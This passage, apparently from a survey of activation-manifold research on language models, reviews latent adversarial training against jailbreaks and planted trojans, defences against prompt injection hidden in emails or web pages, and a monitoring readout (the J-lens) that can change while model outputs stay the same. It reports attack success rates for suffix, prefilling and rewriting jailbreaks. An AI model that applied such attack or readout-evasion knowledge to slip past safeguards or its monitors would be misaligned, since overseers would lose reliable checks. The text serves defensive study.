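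Casper and colleagues also planted trojans, hidden triggers that cause a particular response, in their models. In a Llama-2 chat model, perturbing hidden activations removed the trojans better than perturbing embeddings on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings of each method strengthened the trojans. The results depended heavily on which layer they perturbed, and they found no principled way to choose the radius.

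In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) chose perturbations that make a particular harmful answer more likely, rather than merely making the right answer less likely. They perturbed only the activations of the prompt, usually at four layers spread through the network, each with its own limit on the perturbation. The table compares an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3 model before further training, after ordinary training to refuse harmful requests, and after refusal training with both embeddings and hidden activations perturbed.

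| | Original | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge test (MMLU) | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Attack success: another model rewrites the request | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attack success: attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Attack success: optimised suffix (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
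| Attack success: many examples plus optimised suffix | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

All four attacks use real text, so the benefit of training on activations that no text produces carried over to text. This training lowered the knowledge test score by about 2.5 points and took nine times the computation of ordinary refusal training. The table doesn't show how much the hidden perturbations contributed, because the Llama-3 tests did not include a model trained on perturbed embeddings alone. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that the automatic grader overcounted successful attacks, but they still found some jailbreaks by hand.

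Later work keeps the same basic method but changes the perturbations or the goal. *Same Question, Different Words* (2025) uses latent adversarial training to make answers less sensitive to a prompt's wording. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) trains on random perturbations of selected layers, then averages the new weights with the original ones to limit the loss of ability. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) perturbs activations in several directions to cover more kinds of behaviour. It acknowledges that any such set of directions is a local, linear approximation, whereas real jailbreaks probably lie on a curved manifold.

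### Useful caution or wasted capacity

Casper and colleagues see an advantage in activations that no input can produce, because a perturbation may set off a failure even when developers haven't found a prompt that causes it. This matters most for trojans, whose triggers could be almost anything. Sheshadri and colleagues report that targeted perturbations helped remove trojans without knowledge of the trigger.

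Perturbations are also much faster to compute than token sequences. Sheshadri and colleagues used a Llama-2 model to compare their method with R2D2, which trains on optimised suffixes made of real tokens. Their method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure and used less than 1/700 of the computation.

The opposing argument is that a model has limited capacity, and training it to behave well on impossible activations uses capacity it needs for real text. Ordinary refusal training did not lower the Llama-3 model's score on the knowledge test, so the drop of about 2.5 points came from adding the perturbations. This fits the argument but does not show that limited capacity caused the drop.

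Developers can avoid impossible activations by training on real text. Chen and colleagues trained this way against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. Searching for attacks among tokens is much harder than searching a continuous space, but they argue that training on the strongest attacks they can find makes a model robust to even stronger ones it has not seen.

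Chen and colleagues train on injections written in real text, choosing the strongest of 240 candidates for each example. They tested a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model on realistic agent tasks, giving the attacker 800 attempts at each. The attacker succeeded on 8.8% of the tasks, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence that trains on simple injections from a fixed template. They also found no noticeable loss of ability on nine benchmarks.

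Meta-SecAlign's developers reported that fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time, but newer attacks that adapt to the model succeed more than 95% of the time. The low success rates in Sheshadri and colleagues' Llama-3 table might also rise under adaptive attacks.

A large radius can also do direct harm. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a ball around an image can contain images of another class. Similarly, perturbing a harmful request could move its activations close to those of a harmless one. A model that still refuses after such a perturbation has learned to ignore a real difference between requests. The 99.8% compliance in the table suggests this was not a serious problem at the radius used.

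The disagreement is about whether perturbations and real attacks exploit the same weaknesses inside the network. The results from 2024 show only partial overlap, since training on perturbations reduced the success of text attacks but some jailbreaks still worked. Developers with the resources to search for strong text attacks can train on inputs that the model could actually receive, and the results of Chen and colleagues suggest that this need not reduce the model's ordinary ability.

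### Natural and synthetic activations

Even without adversarial training, language models tolerate some perturbation of their activations. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that the models' layers move unnatural activations back towards natural ones.

One experiment passed natural activations and synthetic ones with the same mean and covariance through several models. Natural activations usually grow in length from layer to layer, while the synthetic ones shrank at many layers. At the layer where growth best separated the two, a random natural activation grew more than a random synthetic one between 96.5% and 99.7% of the time, depending on the model. Natural activations therefore have structure that their covariance does not capture, and a flat subspace from principal component analysis would not capture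 it either.

After more layers, the synthetic activations grew at nearly the natural rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction. The evidence is indirect, because two activations can grow at the same rate without being close together. If they are right, error correction would limit the damage from small perturbations off the manifold, but it would not protect against perturbations chosen to defeat it.

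### A readout that depends on behaviour off the manifold

The slope of a network off the activation manifold also matters to people who try to read its internal states. Mackey and colleagues studied the J-lens, a tool that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026 to estimate which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce. It uses the Jacobian J, the matrix of rates at which each number in the final layer changes with each number in an earlier layer. The J-lens averages J over many texts, multiplies an activation h by the average, and passes the result through the model's output step U:

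readout = U · E[J] · h

Mackey and colleagues split the activation h into a tangent and a normal part. To estimate the tangent directions, they took the embeddings nearest to each token's embedding, found the main directions in which these neighbors vary, and calculated how the network's layers transform those directions. They then checked how high the J-lens ranked words that were relevant to the task, such as an intermediate result in a sum. The table gives the median rank, averaged over six sets of tests, and lower is better.

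| Model | Whole activation | Tangent part | Normal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 461.8 | 137.0 | 9,609.4 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 251.3 | 169.5 | 528.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 23.9 | 19.4 | 278.5 |

By this measure, most of the readable content was in the tangent part. Exceptions included arithmetic in OLMo, where the normal part gave better results than the whole activation.

Splitting the Jacobian gave a very different result:

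E[J] = E[J·P_T] + E[J·P_N]

P_T keeps only the tangent part of a change in the activation, and P_N only the normal part. The model's behaviour on the activation manifold determines the tangent term but not the normal one. Building on Anders and colleagues' theorem about free normal slopes, Mackey and colleagues proved that two smooth functions can agree everywhere on the manifold while their normal terms differ by any matrix, provided only that no single direction is tangent to the manifold almost everywhere.

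Using only the tangent term would protect the J-lens from this problem, but it substantially reduces performance. Mackey and colleagues had expected that the tangent term might work equally well alone, but much of the useful signal was in the normal term. One reason is that the tangent contributions from different activations partly cancel when averaged, especially in the middle and later layers. Anders and colleagues repaired manipulated explanations of image classifiers by projecting them onto tangent directions, but the same projection removes much of the J-lens's useful signal.

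Readouts of this kind can therefore change while the model's outputs stay the same, and Mackey and colleagues confirmed this in a real language model. A developer who monitors a model with the J-lens can't assume that unchanged behaviour means an unchanged readout, or that a clean readout rules out a problem. It is less certain that the tangent version fails, because on Qwen it kept improving as the researchers averaged over more text.

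### Steering along and off the activation manifold

Steering changes a model's behaviour by changing its activations as it runs. The usual method adds a fixed vector, which moves the activation in a straight line. If the activation manifold is curved, a straight line leaves it.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested the effect with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They averaged a Llama model's activations for each correct answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For days of the week, the curve is a loop with the days in order. They then moved activations from one day to another, either along the loop or in a straight line.

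If the days lay on a perfect circle, Tuesday and Friday would be about 154° apart, and the midpoint of the straight line between them would be only 22% of the radius from the centre, almost equally far from every day. The real loop is less regular, but the model behaved much as expected from a circle. The most probable answer moved through the days in order along the loop, whereas along the straight line probability jumped between days that are not neighbours and sometimes went to unrelated words.

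Wurgaft and colleagues also fitted a curve to the model's natural output probabilities and measured the total deviation of the steered outputs from that curve.

| Task | Steering along the manifold | Steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Part of this advantage is built in, because the curve passes through average activations that already correspond to natural answers. Wurgaft and colleagues avoided some of this circularity by working in the opposite direction. They searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs, without requiring the activations to follow the curve. The paths they found were closer to the curve than straight lines were. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) likewise found that straight-line steering moved a model's predictions away from the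 intended probability distribution, while steering along a fitted curve kept them closer.

These experiments measured next-token probabilities, not the fluency of longer text. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on fluency in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*. They trained a diffusion model on a billion activations from a Llama model. After ordinary steering, they added noise to the activation and removed it with the diffusion model, the same method DiffPure uses to clean images. This moves the activation back towards natural ones.

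In one example, steering towards scientific testing methods made the model repeat the same phrase. With the correction, it wrote a normal sentence on the subject. Luo and colleagues also had a language model grade steered text for fluency and for how well the steering worked. In tests on sentiment, personas and 500 randomly chosen steering directions, the correction gave more fluent text at the same strength of effect. Comparing at equal strength matters because a correction that simply undid the steering would also make the text more fluent.

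Leaving the manifold can therefore damage fluency, but doesn't always. Finlayson and colleagues note that models often stay coherent under steering, and describe steering as moving an activation from one stable region to another. *Why Steering Works* (2026) models the loss of ability as growing with distance from the manifold, but this is a theoretical assumption, not a measurement.

### Doubts about a manifold of text

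Text doesn't seem to form a smooth manifold, which would have the same dimension everywhere. Mackey and colleagues cite Robinson and colleagues (2024), who found that the token embeddings of language models form a stratified manifold, which consists of pieces of different dimension joined together.

A similar shape arises if, as a common theory holds, each activation is a sum of a few concept vectors with positive weights. The activation for "Paris" might combine "France", "capital cities" and "art". Suppose there are only three concepts, at right angles to each other, and each activation uses at most two. The possible activations then form three flat quarter-planes, which meet along the three lines where only one concept is present. There is no single tangent plane on those lines, so the split into tangent and normal directions is not well defined there.

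Such joins also make tangent directions hard to estimate from neighbouring activations, because some neighbours may belong to a different piece. Mackey and colleagues saw this in a small network whose true structure they knew. In OLMo, their two methods for estimating tangent directions agreed barely more than random subspaces would, so at least one must be inaccurate there. Their theorem assumes a smooth manifold, but the freedom it describes requires only directions in which real activations don't vary, and a union of thin pieces also has such directions.

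The curves of Wurgaft and colleagues avoid the joins because each covers one simple concept whose order is known in advance. Even so, the fitting method constructs part of each manifold. For example, no day lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, so there are no real answers to average for the stretch of curve between them. Wurgaft and colleagues leave open whether more abstract behaviour, such as refusing a request, has a geometry that anyone could fit this way.
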